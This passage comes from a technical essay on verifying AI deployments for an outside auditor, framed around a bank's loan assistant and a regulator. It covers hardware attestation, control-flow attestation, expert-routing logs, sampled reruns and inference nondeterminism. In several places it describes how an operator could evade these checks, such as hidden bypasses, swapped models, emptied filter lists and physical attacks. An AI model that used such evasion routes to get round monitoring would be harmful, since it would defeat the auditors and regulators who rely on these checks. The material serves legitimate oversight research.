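Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the best-documented deployment, a service introduced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the measurements of all the service's software in an append-only public log. Before sending anything, the user's device asks for attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can decrypt it. The device does this automatically, whereas the bank's applicants would need an app to check signatures for them.

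Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a release can be in use for weeks before outsiders can inspect it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download a release and run it on their own Mac.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an analysis by a security company, objects that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. This is a serious weakness for an audit of Apple itself, since Apple designs the chips, writes the software and certifies the servers. As a partial outside check, the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the system that prepares the servers for service. Its report, published by Apple (2026), covers the year to April 2026.

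Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, partly answers the objection. The service now also runs in Google's data centres on Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two separate vendors, so forging it would require compromising more than one manufacturer. Apple still decides which software its devices accept. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

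Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design, not a product, for protecting users' data and the company's weights from theft. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small loader inside decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. The loader accepts only programs with a signature showing that several engineers have reviewed them. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only to a loader with a valid hardware report, so an altered loader could not decrypt prompts or weights.

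How much these checks help an auditor depends on who runs the key server. If Anthropic runs it, the checks protect Anthropic against intruders but give an outsider little evidence about Anthropic. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers. It also mentions that the loader might one day require a safety classifier's signature before running the model. A similar rule would make it impossible to skip the bank's filter, which is much better than only recording that the filter was loaded.

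Customers of the largest model providers can't yet get reports like these. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon offered protected machines but didn't protect their model services the same way, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference for customers. It estimates that providers could adapt existing infrastructure within two or three years if a regulator required it. Microsoft is further along. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its Azure cloud runs a language model inside an Intel TDX machine, under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. The list covers most of what the bank declared. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that manufacturers' reports still don't follow a common standard, so an auditor needs separate tools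 for each.

Attestation can also tie a model in use to an earlier safety test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test inside a TEE, which publishes a signed statement linking the digests of the model and the test to the result. When a user later sends a prompt, the TEE checks that the model has the same digest and signs the prompt, the answer and the test result together. A provider therefore can't pass the test with one model and serve another under the same signed statement.

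In an optional first step, the provider loads the original weights into a TEE, which quantizes them and signs the digests of both versions. This would solve the bank's problem that a publisher's signature no longer matches a downloaded model once the bank converts it to 8 bits.

The prototype was slow because it ran on CPUs. Generating 100,000 tokens with a small 4-bit model cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of unprotected CPU cores, and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU at 16 bits. The CPUs account for most of the cost gap, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to be far cheaper.

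### What a valid report leaves open

Even a perfect hardware report shows only what the server loaded. The filter may be in memory while the model server sends drafts straight to applicants, and the register will still hold a93b…. If the server's code is open, the auditor can check it for routes around the filter. Finding none is reasonable evidence that the filter ran, as long as the code is short enough to read and no setting can switch the filter off. Otherwise the auditor needs attestation of the path the program took, which requires other methods.

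The auditor also has to know what the digest was computed from. Imamura notes that when software is secret and the developer supplies only the expected digest, a matching report shows that "something with this digest" is running. The developer could have put a hidden bypass in the program before computing the digest.

Publishing the source code isn't enough to solve this, because servers run compiled programs. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date, and then the digests don't match. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. An auditor can then read the code, compile it and compare the digest with the one in the hardware report. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of TEE software, found that reproducible builds "remain the exception rather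 than the norm". So in most cases a user can confirm which compiled file is running, but not that it came from the published source.

Imamura proposes a way to check secret code. One TEE compiles it and signs the digests of the source and the compiled program, while another runs agreed tests on the same source and signs the results. The auditor only has to inspect the two TEE programs, which are public. The prototype has so far run a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script. A developer could run many tests and show only the good results, so the regulator should specify the tests in advance.

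None of this works well for weights. They have no source code that a person could read to predict the model's behaviour, and retraining is no substitute for a reproducible build. For a secret model, Cai and colleagues check only that the same name always goes with the same digest. This would show the regulator that the bank hasn't changed the large model since March, so the tests from March would still apply, but any flaw they missed would still be there.

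Every report also depends on the manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) says that the lowest layers of a processor's own software are secret and that nobody outside the company can rebuild them, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. It offers two reasons for accepting this: the manufacturer gives every customer the same version, so the bank can't order a special one, and the report reliably identifies the version, so an auditor can reject an outdated one. The manufacturer can also revoke the certificates for versions with a security flaw. In my example, the bank would then have to update its servers before the regulator accepted another report.

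Physical access is the most serious weakness. Researchers with access to the machine have broken the protections of current TEEs and could then forge reports. Apple, which makes its own server chips, designs its servers with such attacks in mind. It photographs the parts of each server before sealing it, checks them again at the data centre with an outside observer present, and routes requests so that nobody can steer a particular user's requests to a compromised machine. *KNOX* excludes physical attacks from the threats it considers.

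Imamura advises keeping the hardware away from anyone with a reason to cheat, for example by renting it from a neutral cloud company. A bank that runs the loan assistant in its own building has both the motive and the access to cheat, so reports from its hardware deserve less trust than the same reports from rented servers. Renting helps less when the cloud company also supplies the model, because that company controls the machines and might save money by substituting a cheaper model.

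## Records of the execution path, in programs and in neural networks

A hardware report doesn't by itself show that the bank's software used the filter after loading it. To check this, the auditor needs a record of the path execution took through the software. Security researchers have built such records since 2016, mostly for small devices such as medical pumps. The method works poorly for neural networks because a network goes through almost the same steps whatever it computes.

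### A running hash of the branches

A program consists of short blocks of instructions. At the end of a block it may branch, continuing with one of several other blocks depending on some condition. The control-flow graph maps all the blocks and the permitted moves between them. In control-flow attestation, a device sends the auditor a signed report of the path a program took through this graph.

*C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the technique because remote attestation misses an important kind of attack. An attacker who can overwrite an address in a program's memory can make the program jump between pieces of its own code in an order the programmer never intended. Because this doesn't change the code, the code's digest stays the same.

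With C-FLAT, the auditor first works out the control-flow graph and calculates one value for each permitted path. To start a check, the auditor sends the device a fresh random number. While the program runs, a protected part of the processor updates a running hash at every branch:

$$H_i = H(H_{i-1} \,\|\, N_i)$$

where $N_i$ identifies the block that the program is leaving and the starting value is zero. At the end, the device signs the result together with the random number. The construction is the same as in a hash chain of log entries, with blocks of code in place of the entries.

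Suppose the loan assistant's main program has six blocks and two branches. Block 1 reads the question and branches on its topic, to block 2, which calls the large model, or block 3, which calls the small one. Both lead to block 4, which runs the filter and branches on the verdict. Block 5 sends the draft to the applicant, and block 6 sends an apology instead. The program then has four permitted paths (with made-up values, and counting the last block too):

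| Path | Final value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3ac1… | Large model, draft sent |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | 90be… | Large model, draft blocked |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | d417… | Small model, draft sent |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | 6f58… | Small model, draft blocked |

If an intruder made the program jump from block 2 straight to block 5, the final value would match none of these, so the auditor would know that something had gone wrong. If the program sent a loan question to the small model, the final value would be d417…, which matches a permitted path, but a regulator who knows the question can see that the program took the wrong path for it. Abera and colleagues give a similar example, in which an attacker changes the variable that records whether a user has logged in, and the program then takes a permitted path meant only for privileged users.

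A defence that only blocks illegal jumps would miss both of these wrong turns. *HPCCFA* (2026) likewise distinguishes control-flow integrity, which prevents certain attacks as they happen, from control-flow attestation, which lets someone verify afterwards which path the program followed.

Loops need separate treatment. If the filter checks a 12-sentence draft one sentence at a time and finds each one clean or suspicious, there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible sequences, each with its own final value. C-FLAT treats the loop as a separate small program, hashes each pass separately and counts how often each result occurs. The auditor receives two hashes with their counts, for example 11 clean passes and one suspicious one. The counts don't record the order of the sentences, but this seldom matters.

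Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi 2 running the control software of an open-source syringe pump, a program of 13,000 instructions. The dose affects only how many times one loop runs, so the main hash was the same for every dose, and the researchers could tell from the loop count how much fluid the pump had dispensed. They also used the count to detect when they had tampered with the stored dose.

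The extra time grew in proportion to the number of branches and other jumps. Attestation added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed half a millilitre and 4.8 seconds when it dispensed two. At typical flow rates either dose takes an hour, so the overhead was between 0.03% and 0.13%. These percentages are low mainly because the pump spends most of the hour waiting, whereas a busy server has little idle time to absorb the extra work.

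### Cost, too many paths and missing reports

C-FLAT slows a program down because it replaces every branch instruction with a call to the measuring software. *LO-FAT* (Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by moving the recording into hardware that monitors the processor. In simulations, the program ran at full speed without any changes to its code, and the extra circuits added about 20% to the chip's logic. However, the operator needs a new chip.

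Even apart from loops, the number of permitted paths can become unmanageable. A program with 20 independent two-way branches has more than a million. *OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2020) points out that an auditor can't calculate all the valid hashes in advance, so an uncompromised device may report a hash that the auditor doesn't recognise. It therefore records one bit for each two-way branch, along with the destination of any jump that the program computes as it runs. It hashes only function returns, because they are frequent and the auditor can work out where each one should lead.

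The auditor then uses the bits to trace the execution path through the graph. For the loan assistant, two bits would be enough, one for the model and one for the filter's verdict. In tests on five small programs, the average slowdown was 2.7%, and the records took up about 2% of the space they would have needed if every return had been written out. The syringe pump's record shrank from 42,941 bytes to 69.

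A compromised device may also withhold its report. The auditor can treat a missing report as a failed check, but then has no record of what went wrong. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2023), in *ACFA*, built hardware that interrupts the program when a timer runs out, the log is full or the program finishes. The software can't disable these interrupts. The device then sends its log and stays paused until the auditor approves the log. If the log shows an attack, the auditor can order a repair. The design added about 18.7% to the hardware of a very simple processor.

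An attacker who jams the network can then keep the device paused. Caulfield and colleagues also describe a looser policy that lets the program resume after a time limit. A bank would almost certainly prefer the looser policy, since otherwise its assistant would go offline whenever the regulator was slow to reply.

A record of the path also supplements the proofs of execution described earlier, which show that code ran from start to finish and produced a certain output. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik (2020), in *Tiny-CFA*, note that such a proof assumes the code has no bugs an attacker could exploit. They modify the program to write its path into its own output, which the proof already covers, so the device needs no hardware beyond what the proof of execution requires.

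All of these tests used small programs on simple devices. Abera and colleagues say that C-FLAT is not meant for arbitrarily complex software, and the software that serves a large language model is far more complex than a syringe pump's. The bank could put the request router and the calls to the models and filter in one short program and attest the path through it. A regulator could read a program that short and use a hardware report to check that the bank was running it. The path record would also show which way each request went and give evidence that nobody hijacked the program while it ran.

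### Changed data on an unchanged path

Control-flow attestation is known to miss attacks that change a program's data without changing its execution path. Abera and colleagues describe a program that reads data from a stored memory address and sends it over the network. If an attacker changes the address to that of a secret key, the program sends the key. It still executes the same instructions in the same order, so the hash is correct.

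The loan assistant has several such weak points. If somebody emptied the list of phrases the filter looks for, the filter would still run on every draft but would pass all of them. Editing the system prompt would also leave the execution path unchanged.

Sun and colleagues close part of this gap. Programmers mark the variables that matter, and the compiler (the software that translates source code into instructions) adds those that determine which branches the program takes. Each time the program writes one of these variables, a protected part of the processor saves a copy. Each time the program reads the variable, the processor compares it with that copy. In their example of a robotic arm, this would detect an attacker who leaves the "move" command alone but changes the destination. But the method only detects changes made between writing and reading. If the bank itself loads the wrong system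 prompt, the copy will match the variable and the error will go undetected.

Caulfield and colleagues mention a more thorough remedy, which is to also log all the data the program reads from outside, so that the auditor can replay the run. For a syringe pump, this data is a few bytes. For the bank's large model, it would include 140 gigabytes of weights, which determine almost everything an auditor would want to know.

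### Two models with the same path

In a dense network, unlike a mixture of experts, every layer uses all its weights for every token. Consider a tiny one with two inputs, two activations in the first layer and one output. As before, $\phi$ turns negative numbers into zero. The inputs are 2 and 1, perhaps an applicant's income and debts on some scale, and a positive output means "yes". Models A and B have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and sizes of layers, but different weights:

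| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First activation, $h_1$ | $\phi(0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1) = 2$ | $\phi(1 \cdot 2 - 0.5 \cdot 1) = 1.5$ |
| Second activation, $h_2$ | $\phi(1 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1) = 1$ | $\phi(0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1) = 2$ |
| Output, $y$ | $1 \cdot 2 - 0.5 \cdot 1 = 1.5$ | $1 \cdot 1.5 - 1 \cdot 2 = -0.5$ |

Model A accepts the applicant and Model B rejects them. Both perform six multiplications, three additions and two applications of $\phi$, in the same order, as they would for any other applicant. Their branch records are identical. A programmer could write $\phi$ as a branch ("if the number is negative, use zero"), although GPUs normally compute it with a single instruction that takes the larger of two numbers. Even with the branch, the records would match for this applicant, because all four sums inside $\phi$ are positive.

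Model A's activations are 2, 1 and 1.5, while Model B's are 1.5, 2 and −0.5. An auditor with Model A's weights could recompute its three values and see that Model B's record didn't match. One input doesn't fully identify the weights, since first-layer weights of 1 and 0 would also have given $h_1 = 2$. But a real answer involves many thousands of activations for each of hundreds of tokens, and a different model is very unlikely to reproduce them all.

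The branch record of a real language model shows how many layers the model has and how many forward passes it made, which reveals the length of the answer. The regulator could therefore use it to tell the bank's large model from the small one if they have different numbers of layers. The regulator could also detect a switch from 16 bits to 8, because GPUs usually run different programs for different precisions. But if the bank retrained the large model in May and didn't tell the regulator, the record would look the same as in March.

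*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended control-flow attestation to GPUs and tested it on neural networks. A CPU program gives a GPU work by launching kernels, small programs that each perform an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A kernel may run thousands of threads at once, too many to log separately. But the GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction at the same time, so WarpGuard logs one entry per group, and more only if threads in the group take different paths.

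WarpGuard also records which kernel the CPU launched, from which point in its program and with how many threads. The auditor compares this record with a list of the launches allowed at each point. In one scenario, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another of the robot's own networks, which reports "no obstacle" most of the time. Both networks are genuine, so checking them against an inventory of approved files would not reveal the swap, but the second network isn't on the list for that point.

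This catches substitution only if the two networks use different kernels. WarpGuard identifies a kernel by a hash of its instructions, and a network's weights normally reach the kernel as data. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore run on the same kernels, in which case WarpGuard would not distinguish them. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that only change data on the GPU. They also report that, for reasons of speed, GPU code extremely rarely contains branches or jumps that an attacker could redirect by changing data, and that they found none in their tests. This helps WarpGuard's accuracy, but it also means that the execution path carries little information about what the network computed.

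Logging every block also slowed eight neural networks by a factor of 15.5 to 120 on a small board for robots and similar devices. Logging only the start of each function slowed them by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. WarpGuard also relies on the integrity of the operating system and the GPU's drivers, which the bank controls, so it could help the bank against an intruder but would give a regulator little protection against the bank.

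### Which experts handled a token

A mixture of experts falls between an ordinary program and a dense network. Its expert router makes a discrete choice for every token, rather like a branch, and the server can log it. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, write the output of such a layer as

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{R_i(x)}{\sum_{j \in S} R_j(x)}\, E_i(x)$$

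where $x$ holds the activations for one token, $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ computes from them, $R_i(x)$ is the expert router's score for that expert, and $S$ is the set of experts with the highest scores. The log would contain $S$ for each token and each layer.

The main test model, Qwen3-30B, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and routes each token to eight experts per layer. Identifying one of 128 experts takes seven bits, so the log needs $48 \times 8 \times 7 = 2{,}688$ bits, or 336 bytes, per token. Storing just one set of activations per layer, 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, would take 197 kilobytes per token, nearly 600 times as much.

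The log of chosen experts is also fairly distinctive. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts out of 128, so an unrelated model would almost never make the same choices throughout an answer. A quantized or lightly retrained copy might make most of them, and the bank would probably be more tempted to substitute that. The log doesn't directly record anything about the weights inside the chosen experts. Because the bank's software writes the log, the auditor has to recompute the expert router's scores to verify it, which requires the activations and the router's weights.

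The server might not run the experts that the router chose. *Hierarchical Copula-Gumbel-Top-K Routing* (2026) mentions several adjustments made after the router chooses. Some systems cap the number of tokens that an expert can handle, and surplus tokens skip that expert. In others, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. The log counts as a record of execution only if it includes the effect of these adjustments.

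A server usually processes different people's requests together in a batch, one token from each request at a time. Much of the delay comes from fetching the experts' weights from memory, and it grows with the number of different experts the batch uses. When there are 16 requests and each token uses eight of 128 experts, Oncescu and colleagues expect the batch to use 82 different experts.

They reduce this number in two steps. Each token keeps only its few highest-ranked experts. It then fills its remaining places with lower-ranked experts that the server has to fetch anyway for other requests. Suppose a layer normally uses four experts per token, each token keeps its first two, and the router ranks the experts for the applicant's token as 5, 9, 2, 7, 11, 4. Ordinary routing would use experts 5, 9, 2 and 7. With the new method, the choice depends on who else is using the assistant:

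| Other request in the batch | Experts for the applicant's token |
|---|---|
| None | 5, 9 |
| One that needs experts 7 and 4 | 5, 9, 7, 4 |
| One that needs experts 2 and 11 | 5, 9, 2, 11 |

With 16 requests at a time, this cut the delay in the expert layers by 39% for Qwen3-30B and 15% for the larger Qwen3-235B, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy, so the bank would have a good reason to use it.

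A regulator who reran the applicant's question alone would then get different experts and activations from those in the log, even if the bank were honest. To make sense of the log, the regulator would also need the list of experts that the server had fetched at each step. The regulator would learn little about other applicants from that list, but would need their questions too to check that it was true.

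According to *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), small amounts of meaningless noise can change which experts a standard router picks, and some layers are much more sensitive than others. Rounding differences between chips could have the same effect, so a few mismatched experts are weak evidence of substitution. The auditor would first have to measure how often the chosen experts differ between two honest runs.

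### A ledger inside the expert router

Even an accurate log of expert choices doesn't show why the router made them. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, September 2026) introduces SA-MoE, a modified architecture that produces part of the explanation as a by-product of running the model.

Normally, each layer's expert router reads the token's hidden representation, the list of activations that the layers pass along and that the experts also use. In SA-MoE the routers also read a list of 128 numbers called the state, which the experts can't see. The state starts at zero in every forward pass. After each layer, a trained part of the network adds something to it. The state therefore equals the sum of all the changes so far, and its effect on any later choice splits into one term per earlier layer:

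$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot s_L = \sum_{\ell < L} (w_a - w_b) \cdot \Delta s_\ell$$

Here $s_L$ is the state when it reaches layer $L$, $\Delta s_\ell$ is the change that layer $\ell$ made, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights that layer $L$'s router uses to score experts $a$ and $b$ from the state. The left side is how much higher expert $a$ scores than expert $b$. Javat and Kazakov call the terms on the right the routing ledger.

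Take a state with only two numbers, three earlier layers and $w_a - w_b = (0.6, -0.5)$:

| Earlier layer | Change to the state | Ledger entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, −1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.32 |
| Total | (1.3, −0.6) | 1.08 |

The state favours expert $a$ by 1.08, mostly because of layers 1 and 2, while layer 3 reduced this margin slightly. The model keeps each number in the state between −5 and 5. The ledger uses the changes after this limit is applied, so the sum is exact.

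Javat and Kazakov converted two small dense models, SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters and Gemma with 270 million, into SA-MoE mixtures of experts with about 1.4 billion parameters each. Every token uses two of 16 experts plus one that always runs. They trained each version on about 30 billion tokens, three times with different random seeds. For comparison, they also trained ordinary mixtures of experts and a variant whose state holds only the latest change.

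The routers came to rely heavily on the state. Removing it from a router's calculation changed the chosen pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions for SmolLM2 and 69.9% for Gemma. The hidden representation stayed fixed in this test and the later layers didn't run again, so the percentages don't measure how often the model's answer would have changed.

Javat and Kazakov also erased individual changes that ranked highest in the ledger and reran the rest of the model. This altered later expert choices but shifted the next-token probabilities only slightly. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged 0.0016 for SmolLM2 and 0.0162 for Gemma.

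Changes before the latest one made up more than 90% of the ledger's total, ignoring signs. The full state was also better than the latest-change variant at predicting the top-ranked expert four or eight layers later, by 19.4 percentage points for SmolLM2 and 12.2 for Gemma. But when the researchers trained a tool to extract information about future choices from the ordinary hidden representation, they found at least as much there.

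The state added less than 1% to the computation and had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. SmolLM2's scores on four standard tests also held up, but the Gemma results varied too much to rule out a drop of more than one percentage point.

Javat and Kazakov note that the ledger accounts only for the state's influence on routing, while the hidden representation also affects every choice. Nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers in the state. The experiments cover two small model families, and they don't claim that the ledger makes a model safer. Other methods can recover similar information from ordinary mixtures of experts without a new architecture.

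The larger problem for an audit is that the bank would have to adopt a model trained in this way and would then write the ledger itself. The entries always add up correctly, even for a substitute model, so an auditor needs the same outside evidence for the ledger as for any other log.

### Running and making a difference

Every part of a dense network runs for every token, so the useful question is whether a particular part affected the answer, not whether it ran. Researchers study this mainly with ablation and attribution.

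Ablation applies the earlier test for whole components to a part of a network, by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. In Model A, setting $h_1$ to zero changes the output from 1.5 to −0.5, so the applicant gets a "no". Setting $h_2$ to zero raises the output to 2, and the answer is still "yes". The execution trace includes both activations, but its values of 2, 1 and 1.5 don't show that only $h_1$ was needed for the "yes".

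Attribution estimates each part's effect without removing anything. One common method multiplies an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly. For Model A this gives $2 \times 1 = 2$ for $h_1$ and $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$ for $h_2$. These match the ablation results exactly because the output is a weighted sum. In a deep network, the later layers are more complicated, so the estimates can be far off.

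SA-MoE shows how much even exact accounting can differ from causal effect. Javat and Kazakov ranked the changes to the state by their ledger entries and compared this ranking with one based on the effect of removing each change. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.823 for Gemma but only 0.369 for SmolLM2. A gradient-based score did better, at 0.890 for Gemma and 0.769 for SmolLM2. These figures come from one of the three training runs.

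Ablation can mislead too. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1, and both activations equal 2. Removing either one leaves the answer at "yes", so each seems irrelevant, but removing both changes it to "no". As with whole components, the result depends on what replaces the missing part. An activation may never be zero in normal use, so researchers sometimes substitute an average or the activation from a different input, and these choices can lead to different conclusions.

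The causal question is what would have happened in a different run, which an execution trace doesn't record. With an ordinary program, the auditor can often answer it by reading the code. In the loan assistant, block 4 leads to the apology whenever the filter rejects a draft, so the filter controls what the applicant sees. Nobody can predict the alternative run by reading the weights of a large network, so someone has to compute it, and an auditor who has only the trace can't. If the bank performs the ablation instead, the auditor needs evidence that it did so honestly and on the declared model.

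Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, could help if it found parts that each serve one function. The bank could then declare such a part almost as it declares the filter. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) suggests that experts, the obvious candidates, are too coarse. It ranks the neurons (units that each compute one activation) inside each expert and finds that the most important ones vary with the subject of the text in a way that the choice of experts alone can't explain. A log showing that expert 17 handled a token therefore doesn't show which of that expert's neurons mattered most.

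Javat and Kazakov mention two designs from 2025, MoE-X and MONET, which train experts to have a more interpretable structure from the beginning. They also test a 2026 method that traces an expert router's inputs back to earlier parts of an ordinary model. On their own ordinary mixtures of experts, the method's rankings of those parts correlated at 0.57 to 0.62 with the effects of removing them. This correlation is useful for research but too weak to settle a dispute about one applicant's answer.

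Even with a much better method, the bank would have to prove more than it does for its filter. If it claimed that certain neurons check for unlawful advice, it would have to show this for the exact weights in use, and again after every retraining. The regulator could confirm that the neurons ran, but they run for every token, including those in an unlawful answer.

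## Recomputing a sample of the work

An auditor with a copy of the weights can rerun the same question through the model and compare the result with what the bank sent the applicant. This works well for a neural network because one rerun tests almost all the weights. Rerunning every request would take too much computation, but a random sample is enough to catch a bank that often substitutes something else for the model.

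### How many requests to check

Suppose the bank uses the wrong model for a fraction $r$ of loan questions, and that a rerun always reveals it. One randomly chosen check misses the substitution with probability $1-r$. All of $k$ independent checks miss it with probability $(1-r)^k$, so the chance of catching the bank at least once is

$$P = 1-(1-r)^k$$

If $r$ is 1%, a 95% chance requires $0.99^k$ to be at most 0.05. This gives $k \geq \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, so at least 299 checks are needed.

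| Share of requests with the wrong model | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The bank needs roughly $3/r$ checks, whether it handles ten thousand requests a day or ten million.

The bank must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the regulator will rerun, and a log with witnessed roots can ensure this. The regulator also needs a test that hardly ever raises a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, then by the same formula an honest bank has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 299 checks.

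The regulator can also rerun the filter on recorded drafts. If the bank skipped the filter and wrote "pass", a rerun reveals this only when the filter would have blocked the draft. If the filter would block one draft in a thousand, then $r$ is 0.1% even if the bank never ran it, and the regulator needs about 3,000 checks.

### Why honest reruns give different answers

An auditor who compared outputs word for word would accuse many honest operators. Computers do most of a model's arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every step. With three decimal digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September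 2025), adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab shows that rounding varies between runs of a language model mainly because the number of requests in the batch varies. The software splits long sums differently for small and large batches, so the rounding in one applicant's answer depends on how many other people are using the assistant. A common explanation, that the GPU's processing units each compute part of a sum and the parts are added in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

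To measure the effect, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once two responses differ by one token, the model continues from different texts, so the rest can differ too.

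Recomputing the work on a different GPU can also change the result. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that each generation of NVIDIA GPUs uses different programs for the same multiplication. The circuits that do most of the multiplying also round in undocumented ways that vary by generation. *Hawkeye* (2026) considers an auditor who wants to confirm a provider's next token but has a different GPU. It works out the circuits' rounding rules so that an ordinary processor can imitate them exactly. According to Cooper and colleagues, imitating the circuits this way is about ten times slower.

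Cooper and colleagues also found that a change of date can make outputs differ. One of their test models, Llama 3.2, normally receives the current date in its system prompt. When a test ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs, but none did once they held the date constant. A regulator who reruns a March prompt in June without restoring the March date could also mistake the effect of the date for a difference in hardware.

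### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote new GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these programs, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But a server using them took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers from a model with 8 billion parameters.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work. They reduced the average slowdown to 34%. They also made answers repeatable above temperature zero by computing the random choices from a seed sent with each request. At the time, this worked only for dense models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging.

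*LLM-42* (2026) tries to avoid most of the slowdown. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, regularly checks them against a repeatable computation, and goes back whenever the two disagree. It does this only for requests that need repeatable answers, and *LLM-42* gives auditing as an example. Choosing requests this way is a problem for surprise audits, because if the bank has to turn the feature on for the requests that the regulator will rerun, it knows which ones they are. A random audit therefore requires repeatable answers to every request.

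These methods still require both sides to use the same type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues remove most of this restriction with ReproFuse, a system that avoids the undocumented circuits and always adds in an order set by the size of the tables being multiplied. They tested it on the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, and three generations of GPUs gave exactly the same results in all seven test cases. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method for mixed hardware, but that method is slow. Other parts of the model still use ordinary code, which might behave differently on different GPUs.

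### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

Most services don't use repeatable arithmetic, and different providers run different software. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues therefore designed a test that tolerates ordinary rounding differences (*DiFR*, 2025). The test relies on the operator and the auditor using the same random seed.

A model first gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software turns the logits into probabilities. Many serving programs then sample by a shortcut. They add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total:

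$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $g_i$ is a random number from a distribution that makes each token win as often as its probability requires. Anyone who has the seed can generate the same $g_i$. The auditor computes the totals and scores the operator's token by how far it falls short of the winner:

$$\delta = z_{\text{winner}} - z_{\text{operator's token}}$$

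Suppose the bank's assistant has written "You could borrow up to", the temperature is 1, and the regulator's rerun gives these values:

| Next token | Probability | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the bank sent this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20" | 60% | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| "15" | 30% | 4.3 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0 |
| "10" | 10% | 3.2 | −0.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The declared model should have written "15". If the bank sent "20" instead, rounding could explain the difference, because the two totals are almost equal, but it is unlikely to explain "10". Without the seed, any of the three would have been a plausible random draw.

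The auditor caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs. Checking an answer this way is faster than generating it again, because the auditor can feed in the whole answer at once and get the logits at every position, while generation produces one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking processes three to five times as many tokens per second.

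They tested three open models on 2,000 prompts each. The declared setup used 16-bit precision on NVIDIA H200 GPUs. To produce honest variation, they changed the GPU type, the number of GPUs sharing the work, or the serving software. They then introduced faults, including 4-bit weights, a slightly wrong temperature, a wrong seed and an 8-bit cache (the model's stored calculations for earlier tokens).

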